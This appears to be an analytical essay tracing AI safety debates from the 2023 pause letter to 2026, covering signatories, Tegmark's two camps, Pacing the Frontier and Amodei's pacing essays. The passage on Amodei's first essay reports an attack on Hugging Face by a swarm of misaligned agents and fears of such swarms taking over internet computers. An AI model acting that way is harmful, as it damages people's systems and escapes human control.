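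Mowshowitz read the ban as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence. He noted that the ban's loudest critics didn't expect superintelligence within the next few years. If they were right, a reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect development during that time. But somebody would still have to estimate the chance before each training run, a problem FLI had also left unsolved in 2023.

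One signer wanted FLI to call for a prohibition on AGI as well. The signer argued that anyone with a human-level system could make it superhuman by adding hardware or running many copies, so researchers could not safely stop at human level. Another reader replied that there was probably not enough agreement about AGI yet for such a statement to be useful.

The letter also called for a pause of at least six months, with no test for ending it. The statement instead sets conditions for lifting the prohibition, without a minimum length. In theory the prohibition could end as soon as it began, but in practice it might last for decades.

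FLI wrote even less about enforcement in 2025 than in its 2023 letter, where it had at least named governments as a fallback. A prohibition implies a law, but FLI did not say who should pass it or how anyone would check compliance.

The 2025 statement set a heavier burden of proof than the 2023 letter. The letter's standard, "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", was very high, but a company could at least work toward it. No company can meet the 2025 conditions alone, because scientists must broadly agree and the public must approve. The requirement for public approval is new. In the 2023 letter, FLI said that decisions about humanity's future "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders" but gave the public no part in ending the pause.

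### A ban without a plan

The objections that Mowshowitz collected came mainly from people in AI policy who did not share FLI's view of the danger. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House earlier that year, called the statement counterproductive and silly. His argument ran roughly as follows:

1. Without worldwide coordination, somebody will build superintelligence soon after it becomes technically possible.
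2. A prohibition that works therefore needs a global organization able to stop everyone.
3. Such an organization would have essentially unchecked power, which would be worse.
4. People find the statement easy to sign only because FLI left this out.

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called it a "Stop AI" letter. Mowshowitz found this odd because Krishnan had also said he didn't expect even AGI any time soon.

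Scott Alexander defended vague statements of intent, arguing that people first have to learn that many others share a concern and can then work out specific plans. He also doubted that a prohibition would take the form Ball imagined, and asked why even that form would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark said people were right to want child labor banned before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball answered that restrictions on child labor are far easier to carry out. He also thought that he and Tegmark disagreed about the nature of intelligence.

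Siméon Campos pointed out that governments already ban unsafe technologies without centralizing power, and said developers can prove something is safe before building it. Mowshowitz supported the ban but disagreed that developers can prove safety in advance. He thought developers of superintelligence, like those of most things, could only reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

Ball then explained that he would have stayed silent if FLI had written that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to the condition about safety because he didn't see how existing research could continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had assumed that FLI added the condition as a compromise to win over people like Ball. Mowshowitz suspected that Ball would have objected to a permanent ban too.

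MIRI's draft agreement suggests that Ball was partly right. Its council would not have had unchecked power, because the United States and China could each have blocked it, but the agreement's restrictions on research support his other worry.

Some of Mowshowitz's readers objected to the conditions. One asked whether any technology, from fire to the printing press and the car, had ever met them. This reader concluded that the ban would last until secret military work or Chinese development made it pointless. Another expected the public to ignore the warning after about 20 years of hearing that one thing after another threatened the world.

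### How many people signed

On launch day, The Daily Beast reported more than 2,000 signers. The count had reached 32,214 when Mowshowitz wrote his survey, and the Center for AI Safety later reported over 50,000. By 3 August 2026, FLI's website showed 134,015 signatures for the 2025 statement and 31,810 for the 2023 letter.

The statement therefore has about 4.2 times as many signatures, but some people signed through Ekō, a campaigning organization. plex noticed that Ekō seemed to check names less strictly and that its signatures seemed to count toward the total. At one point the statement's website showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from Ekō. That share is too small to explain the difference between the two totals, although it may have changed since.

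### Twenty-five people from the 2023 debate

Individual names are more informative about the AI safety field than the totals, so the table below covers 25 people whose views on a halt mattered in 2023 because of their work on AI risk or their position at an AI company.

For the letter, this comparison relies on Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), an early copy with 1,377 entries, and on what people said at the time. The copy has some errors, such as listing the chief executive of Getty Images twice, and people missing from it may have signed later. For the statement, the names come from FLI's announcement and Mowshowitz's survey. "Unconfirmed" means only that neither of these two sources lists the person as a signer.

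| Person | 2023 letter | 2025 statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Signed | Signed | Both |
| Stuart Russell | Signed | Signed | Both |
| Nate Soares | Signed | Signed | Both |
| Elon Musk | Signed | Not at launch | 2023 only |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Did not sign | Signed | 2025 only |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Not on early list | Signed | 2025 only, probably |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Declined | Signed | 2025 only |
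| Sam Altman | Did not sign | Not at launch | Neither |
| Dario Amodei | Did not sign | Not at launch | Neither |
| Demis Hassabis | Did not sign | Not at launch | Neither |
| Max Tegmark | Signed | Unconfirmed | Open |
| Anthony Aguirre | Signed | Unconfirmed | Open |
| Jaan Tallinn | Signed | Unconfirmed | Open |
| Connor Leahy | Signed | Unconfirmed | Open |
| Victoria Krakovna | Signed | Unconfirmed | Open |
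| Siméon Campos | Signed | Unconfirmed | Open |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Declined | Unconfirmed | Open |
| Steven Byrnes | Declined | Unconfirmed | Open |
| Matthew Barnett | Opposed it | Unconfirmed | Open |
| Paul Christiano | Not on early list | Unconfirmed | Open |
| Holden Karnofsky | Not on early list | Unconfirmed | Open |
| Evan Hubinger | Not on early list | Unconfirmed | Open |
| Dan Hendrycks | Not on early list | Unconfirmed | Open |
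| Nora Belrose | Not on early list | Unconfirmed | Open |
| Holly Elmore | Not on early list | Unconfirmed | Open |

Three people signed both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement, one signed only the letter, three signed only the statement, and three signed neither. The other 15 cases are unresolved, including those of six people who signed the letter. The entries for Musk, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis are based on a Particle News report that no top executives of the major companies racing toward superintelligence had signed the statement at launch. FLI counted Musk's company xAI among those companies.

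If it is unclear whether someone signed, that does not mean they refused. Tegmark and Aguirre run the organization that wrote the statement, and both promoted it in the announcement, so they very likely signed. Campos defended it in public. Yudkowsky's institute presented its draft agreement as a way to carry out the prohibition. Even a confirmed absence from FLI's lists does not mean that someone thinks AI is safe, since Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the extinction statement.

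Mowshowitz changed his mind the most. In 2023 he refused to sign the letter but was glad it existed. In 2025 he wrote that this had been a mistake. He thought the letter had weakened the extinction statement, which he had signed, and that people had since used the letter "as a club" against anyone who warned about advanced AI, by claiming that person must have wanted a pause. He signed the new statement because it did not ask for a pause or any particular near-term policy.

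This was more consistent than it looks. In 2023 he had wanted people who favored a ban to ask for it openly. FLI openly asked for one in 2025, but only on the systems he feared most.

Kokotajlo called the statement "basically common sense" but acknowledged that it was not a detailed policy. He recalled people at OpenAI saying that the company needed to sell the public on AGI, or people would get angry and not let OpenAI build it.

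Soares would have written a different statement but did not want small differences to stop him from signing. He had treated the 2023 letter in much the same way. Hinton probably signed more because he had left Google since the 2023 letter than because he had changed his mind.

Several people not listed in the table also signed both, including Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology and the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish.

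### Politicians, clergy and artists

FLI got many more prominent people from outside science and technology to sign in 2025 than in 2023. The early copy of the 2023 list includes the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang, the retired US senator Timothy Wirth, a Buddhist teacher, a prize-winning novelist and a production designer who worked on *Avatar*, but most of the names at the top are researchers and company founders.

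The statement's best-known signers cover much more of public life:

- from American politics, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Representative Don Beyer
- from the military, Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff
- from religious life, the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti and the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim
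- from entertainment and royalty, Stephen Fry, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, will.i.am, and Prince Harry and Meghan

The Center for AI Safety called the 2025 signers the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. Many scientists still signed, and FLI counted five Nobel laureates at launch. The physicist John Hopfield was the one future laureate near the top of the 2023 pause letter's list. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Geoffrey Hinton.

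These signers object to different things. Moore called creating superintelligent machines immoral and "completely unnecessary", an objection that would still apply if scientists learned to control them. Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that grooms children and makes money from advertising, but a company could do both with existing models. Beyer wanted developers and policymakers to consider the dangers so that people could enjoy AI's benefits. They could all support a prohibition now but might disagree about lifting it if researchers found a convincing way to make superintelligence safe.

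### Employees of the AI companies

FLI gathered far fewer signatures inside the AI companies. About seven DeepMind employees signed the 2023 letter, including Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar, but apparently nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic did. The early copy of the list also includes four people who worked elsewhere at Google and three at Meta. Particle News identified one OpenAI employee, Leo Gao, among the 2025 signers. It did not give a full count of signers from the AI companies, so this does not show that fewer of their employees signed than in 2023.

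The new statement had less effect on these employees' work in the short term, since it did not clearly cover any of their current projects. But several of their companies had announced that they intended to build superintelligence. An OpenAI employee who signed in 2025 was therefore asking for a ban on the company's stated goal, rather than the six-month delay that a DeepMind researcher had supported by signing in 2023.

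Nine months later, senior staff did sign *Pacing the Frontier*, which called only for the means to slow down. According to Fortune (2026), they included Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind.

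## Whether the 2023 responses created lasting camps

Dean Ball called the Statement on Superintelligence silly in October 2025. Nine months later, while working at OpenAI, he signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected comments by signers, quoted him as writing that it would be negligent to have no plan for slowing AI down. Leo Gao, a colleague who had signed the statement Ball criticized, also signed the new letter. Their shared support for it suggests that the arguments of 2023 did not sort people into fixed camps.

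A camp is a group whose members take the same side on successive questions and have organizations that maintain that side. If the 2023 debate produced camps, four things should be true:

- People's positions in 2023 predict the positions they took later.
- Organizations formed to maintain each side.
- The sides describe each other as opponents.
- Joint statements rarely carry names from both sides.

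The people who now want a halt fit most of this description, but those who rejected one in 2023 fit it much less well, because many have since changed their positions in different ways.

### Organizations that campaign for a halt

Within weeks of the 2023 letter, Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software developer, founded PauseAI to campaign solely for a pause. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which published the letter, had existed long before it and also worked on other issues. PauseAI wants a treaty that stops the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. It relies largely on volunteers, who hold protests and write to politicians. Holly Elmore, who took part in the forum debate of September 2023, leads PauseAI US, a separate American organization.

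ControlAI also started in 2023. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, had worked at Connor Leahy's company Conjecture. ControlAI focuses on persuading legislators to prohibit superintelligence. Stop AI followed in 2024 in the San Francisco area. Its members use civil disobedience, such as blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and want a permanent ban.

PauseAI and Stop AI disagree about whether anyone should ever build superintelligence. In an October 2025 LessWrong discussion, a commenter explaining PauseAI's view wrote that the two groups were nevertheless "currently on exactly the same team", because the question would not matter until there was a moratorium. The commenter also put ControlAI on that team. Another participant mentioned that Elmore had signed the Statement on Superintelligence.

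These groups and MIRI, which took up the same goal in 2023, give supporters of a halt staff, volunteers and draft laws, which they lacked when the letter came out and which will outlast any one petition. Supporters of a halt remain the poorer side. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a LessWrong post of October 2025, claims that far more money goes into making AI safe during a race than into stopping the race. The post gives no figures, and its author did not know whether funders opposed a halt or were just uncomfortable supporting an idea so far outside the Overton window.

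Nobody founded a comparable group of safety researchers to argue against a halt. The AI companies come closest, since they employ hundreds of people to make AI safe while continuing to build it, but a company can change its policy without consulting those employees. By July 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed a request for the means to slow down.

### Tegmark's two sides

Days after FLI released the Statement on Superintelligence, its president wrote on LessWrong that the AI safety community had increasingly split into two camps (Tegmark, 2025, *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*). Camp A wanted to "race to superintelligence safely", usually because its members thought someone would build it anyway and preferred that their own company or country build it first. Camp B did not want anyone to race, because superintelligence might be uncontrollable, help tyrants or cause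 extinction.

Tegmark's main evidence was the difference in who signed two statements. People from both camps had signed the 2023 extinction statement. He later invited the heads of all the American frontier companies to sign the 2025 statement, and none did. He acknowledged that a person's employer did not determine their camp, because someone at a leading company had told him privately that only fear for their career kept them from signing.

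This evidence is partly circular. Tegmark also wrote that a key goal of the 2025 statement was to make people aware of the two camps. Even if a statement divides people on one question, they may divide differently on the next.

Some people who refused to sign had reasons that do not fit Camp A. A commenter who appeared to work at OpenAI found the statement too vague and expected a prohibition to drive development into secrecy, which they considered terrible for safety. They did not argue that their company should win a race, and they encouraged any colleague who agreed with the statement to sign it. Another commenter liked the requirement for scientific consensus but not the one for public support, because many people had opposed things the commenter thought were clearly good, such as the smallpox vaccine and seatbelt laws. Tegmark's division would put both commenters in Camp A with the racers.

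Others said they held both views. One was annoyed that Tegmark's post left out their position. They wanted people to try hard for global coordination while also investing in safety in case it failed, and they thought a relatively responsible developer should not stop alone. Another thought that nobody was ready to build superintelligence and that stopping the race would be extremely hard, and concluded that both camps had a valid point.

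Another suggestion was to recognize a third group that wanted both strategies to receive enough resources. One commenter called this group "fake", meaning that a funder trying to identify people who sincerely worked that way would find almost nobody, whatever people said about themselves. Another replied that a view is not fake just because some people profess it dishonestly. That is correct, but neither commenter had data on how many people belonged to the group.

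The title of Tegmark's post drew more objections than its analysis. One reader thought the distinction was roughly accurate but worried that the post would entrench the groups it described. Another thought it was bad form to encourage factions on LessWrong and would have preferred Tegmark to name a specific disagreement without asking readers to pick a side. A supporter answered that the post ended a misleading alliance between people who wanted to prevent superintelligence and people who wanted to build it.

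*Plan 1 and Plan 2* makes the most constructive criticism. Its author, a pessimist about alignment, described an international stop and safety work during a race as compatible plans. Someone who thought a stop was unlikely to succeed could still say publicly that it would be good. The author feared that asking people to choose sides would push sincere safety researchers at the companies closer to colleagues who mainly wanted status and had convinced themselves that they had to win.

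Surveys would be a better guide to the field than comment threads, but the one that Alaga and Schuett cited in September 2023 covered only 51 experts. Of these, 98 percent agreed that AI laboratories should test their models for dangerous capabilities, and 93 percent that they should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous ones. That is close to unanimous support for a conditional pause. But "sufficiently" left the threshold undefined, so someone who wanted to stop immediately could agree as easily as someone who expected never to reach it. The survey shows how much common ground existed in 2023, but it is little evidence of who would have supported FLI's letter or of opinion since.

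### Opponents or colleagues

Some advocates of a halt were already treating the laboratories as adversaries in October 2023. Leahy and Alfour wanted the safety community to start "coordinating explicitly against orgs (and groups within orgs) that race". A commenter trying to explain their distrust of responsible scaling wrote of "the Connor/ctrl.ai/Conjecture side of the AI Safety space", two years before Tegmark also described the field in terms of sides.

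The sharpest disputes have been about Anthropic, because so many of its staff came from the safety community. One commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* called Amodei "one of the most responsible parties for causing the race conditions" that Anthropic used to justify its own work. The commenter also accused him of lying, or at least of gross negligence, about whether the company would push AI capabilities forward. They wanted people doing safety work at Anthropic to acknowledge how their leader had contributed to the race, but did not object to people choosing safety work during one.

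Another participant went further, arguing that it was no longer respectable to believe safe AI was achievable in a race, since people who believed this would not defend it in public against strong technical criticism. The first commenter disagreed, having explained the arguments for pessimism step by step to several people working on safety during the race. Some had understood every step but still found parts unconvincing, and the commenter thought they were sincere.

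The division also reached effective altruism. Someone who reposted *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* on the Effective Altruism Forum concluded that most of the movement, and especially its money and influence, was in Camp A, and so no longer really thought of themselves as an effective altruist.

Hostility came from the other direction too. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei criticized "doomerism", which he described as thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way. One critic who shared his main concern objected that a person could reasonably think an AI takeover very likely, and that Amodei seemed to dismiss this view along with the unreasonable ones.

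Talk of opposing sides is therefore well established among people who argue about this in public. The people most committed to it are probably overrepresented in such threads, since people with mixed views have less reason to post.

### What the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for

In July 2026 employees of the frontier companies asked the US government to back an international effort to create technical and governance "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They said the companies believed they might soon automate AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They argued that society might need "the option to buy time", but that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone.

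Mowshowitz thought the letter succeeded because it separated preparing for a slowdown from starting one, used the word "pace" instead of earlier campaigners' "pause" or "shutdown", and did not describe the worst dangers. People could sign without agreeing on how likely extinction was or whether it was time to act. The 2023 extinction statement had gained its signers in a similar way.

*Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signers on launch day, including employees of smaller laboratories such as Thinking Machines, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). According to a copy of that day's list, 867 gave their names and 267 stayed anonymous. By 2 August there were 1,324 signers (Willison, 2026), including Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist in 2023.

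Andrew Trask compared the number of signers from each company on the evening of the launch with the company's employee count on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduced his figures.

| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough, since LinkedIn profiles are an imperfect staff list. They also don't measure how many employees disagreed, because the organizers seem to have focused on senior people and the count came within hours of publication. But about half the signers worked at Anthropic, where apparently nobody had signed the 2023 letter.

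The signers still disagreed about stopping. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development", and should prepare for both. A colleague who posts as viemccoy wrote that they did not favor stopping and would fight to prevent a permanent pause. The two might well have disagreed over FLI's request in 2023, but in 2026 both could endorse a request for tools.

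OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He had also discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials. One of Mowshowitz's readers observed that this letter put pressure on the government, whereas letters from employees usually work by pressuring management. The reader doubted that American officials would hand important decisions about a military technology to an international body. Another reader, who sometimes spoke to policymakers, thought such letters were useful because they gave officials cover to act.

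The letter is a limited test of whether people on both sides of the debate would sign the same statement, because only employees of frontier companies could sign it. Soares and Elmore could not have signed. The letter does show that people inside the companies who disagreed about a halt could unite behind a smaller request. Evidence of whether advocates of a halt accepted that request has to come from what they wrote afterwards.

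Soares went through the statement clause by clause. He called it "decent by the standards of 2024" but too soft. He wrote that experts disagreed about whether AI had a small or an overwhelming chance of destroying civilization, and that engineers who disagreed like that about a bridge would close it immediately. He thought security measures and stronger oversight would be useless against AI that was rapidly improving itself. He wished the signers had written that society might need the option to stop before automated research went out of control. He also wrote that he was glad the statement existed and called it progress.

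Mowshowitz preferred Soares's clause but thought the word "stop" would have kept many people from signing. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project raised his estimate of the chance that the world would choose wisely, though he described his figures as guesses. None of the three treated the letter as a trick by the other side, which is how Leahy and Alfour had treated responsible scaling in 2023.

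### Amodei's essays and the replies

Two months later, Amodei (2026) asked for more than preparation, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improved their models. He was convinced because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a swarm of misaligned agents could behave. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over many of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

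He proposed three steps, which companies and governments did not have to take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees, so that they can check its training and safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent it.
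3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Amodei stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

He also thought a pause had made little sense in 2023 because developers would not have known what to do with the time. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 models had become a rich source of evidence, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

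This is the argument for saving a pause until later, which others had made against FLI's letter at the time. If it was Amodei's reason in 2023, he has been consistent and the technology has changed. But Anthropic did not give this reason when reporters asked about the letter in March 2023, and his explanation came more than three years later.

The heads of rival companies responded quickly. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk all supported the proposal. Of the three, only Musk had signed the 2023 letter. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Altman as agreeing "that we need to pace the frontier" and saying that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. He promised that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too.

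Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and an article in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China. On this question the companies' leaders were closer to many of their critics than to the governments whose help they needed. In the interpretations Alberto listed, some readers saw the essay as marketing before Anthropic sold shares to the public, while others thought that pacing was nowhere near enough and that development had to stop entirely.

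In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits were great, and he believed that developers could build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

But he now wanted laws that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous training or releases. The laws would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop the next one. This does not fit Tegmark's account, in which people who want to build superintelligence safely prefer voluntary commitments and their opponents prefer binding rules.

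Anthropic also took some steps by itself. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. It adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period and moved more than 100 employees from capability work to safety and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic, whose chief executive rejected pausing, postponed a large training run for about a quarter of the time that FLI requested in 2023, but continued its other research.

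The next day, Eli Lifland replied for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He supported mandatory risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and found waiting periods promising. He also estimated how much time the measures would gain, giving medians from a model with wide uncertainty. The estimates for waiting periods assume that companies apply them to every improvement as AI development accelerates.

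| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland estimated that the six-week delay in pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued, though he thought his model slightly underestimated this effect. If he is roughly right, the measure most like the pause proposed in 2023 achieves the least, as Steven Byrnes and others had argued about limits on training alone.

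Lifland's main disagreement was about the goal. He thought making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China was much shorter than that, so he thought an international agreement was probably necessary. He wanted the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then negotiate. He suggested MIRI's draft agreement, among others. If the negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

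That plan combines a pause, a treaty and, in the worst case, a race, so it does not fit permanently in either of Tegmark's camps. Its supporters would work with MIRI while a treaty seemed possible, but might end up closer to Amodei if it did not.

Mowshowitz also partly supported the sequel. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he agreed that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that companies should remain liable for the harm they caused. But he complained that evaluators were not getting the full access Anthropic and OpenAI had promised, because the companies wanted to protect their intellectual property. He also saw no explanation of how Amodei would find out that AI could not be built safely.

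He wanted Amodei to answer a question Scott Alexander had asked the laboratories, which was whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone who mattered. Forum members had asked the companies for much the same information in April 2023. Amodei has promised to stop if safety proves impossible, but he has not said whether he would accept a pause that his competitors and China also accepted. Until he does, it is hard to tell whether he disagrees with advocates of a halt about its desirability or only about its feasibility.

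### Five people from 2023 to 2026

Nate Soares has changed his position the least. He signed the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement, and welcomed *Pacing the Frontier*, as imperfect steps toward a halt. Anyone who knew his views in March 2023 could have predicted nearly all of this.

Matthew Barnett has also been predictable, from the opposite side. He opposed the letter, argued against a pause again that September, and in 2025 co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. He later complained on the Effective Altruism Forum that slowing AI had become a sacred value for much of the movement even though it rested on questionable assumptions. He wrote that a prominent member had publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" for starting the company. The writer of one reply identified the critic as Holly Elmore, called her post unreasonable, and said she did not speak for them. Among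 these five, the exchange is the clearest case of former participants in one debate becoming opponents.

Mowshowitz declined to sign the 2023 letter but signed the 2025 statement. In early 2026 he still did not want anyone to force the laboratories to slow down, because he thought it was too soon and the available tools were poor. The attack on Hugging Face led him to think OpenAI might have to stop and fix severe misalignment. He changed his position in response to evidence more than to follow any group, and he criticized FLI, Amodei and Soares.

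Kokotajlo's later position would have been hard to predict from his employer in 2023. He worked at OpenAI in March of that year and apparently did not sign the letter. He left the company in 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly, then started the AI Futures Project and signed the 2025 statement. By the end of 2026, he belonged to a group that wanted to pause AI research as soon as possible.

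Amodei said nothing publicly about FLI's letter but has since asked for a slower pace and for laws to enforce it. Over the same period, Anthropic adopted and then withdrew its conditional promise to pause. Amodei still rejects a general halt, as he apparently did in 2023.

Among these five people, 2023 positions best predicted later ones for the two who already held a strong view for or against stopping. They were much less predictive for the other three, who all became more willing to slow AI development. Five well-known people cannot show how common either pattern is, and people who publish their changes of mind are easier to track than those who quietly stop arguing. Signatures in particular can be a poor guide to later positions, since Musk signed the letter, built a frontier AI company and then endorsed Amodei's call to slow down.

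### Older disagreements, employers and the OpenAI board

The 2023 letter may have revealed existing divisions. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had argued for years about whether AI would become vastly superhuman suddenly or over a longer period, and a participant in the *Plan 1 and Plan 2* discussion still listed this among the main reasons people disagreed about stopping. This disagreement explains the firm views at both ends of the debate better than the letter does, because someone who expects a sudden jump has little reason to trust a plan that depends on warning signs.

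Tegmark's anonymous contact and the 267 unnamed signers of 2026 suggest that some people stayed silent in public because of their jobs. Many employees signed once their companies approved of the request, but employment can explain this only if their private views were already more cautious than their public ones.

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. The dispute probably deepened distrust of the companies, but a month earlier Leahy and Alfour had already published their accusations of lying.
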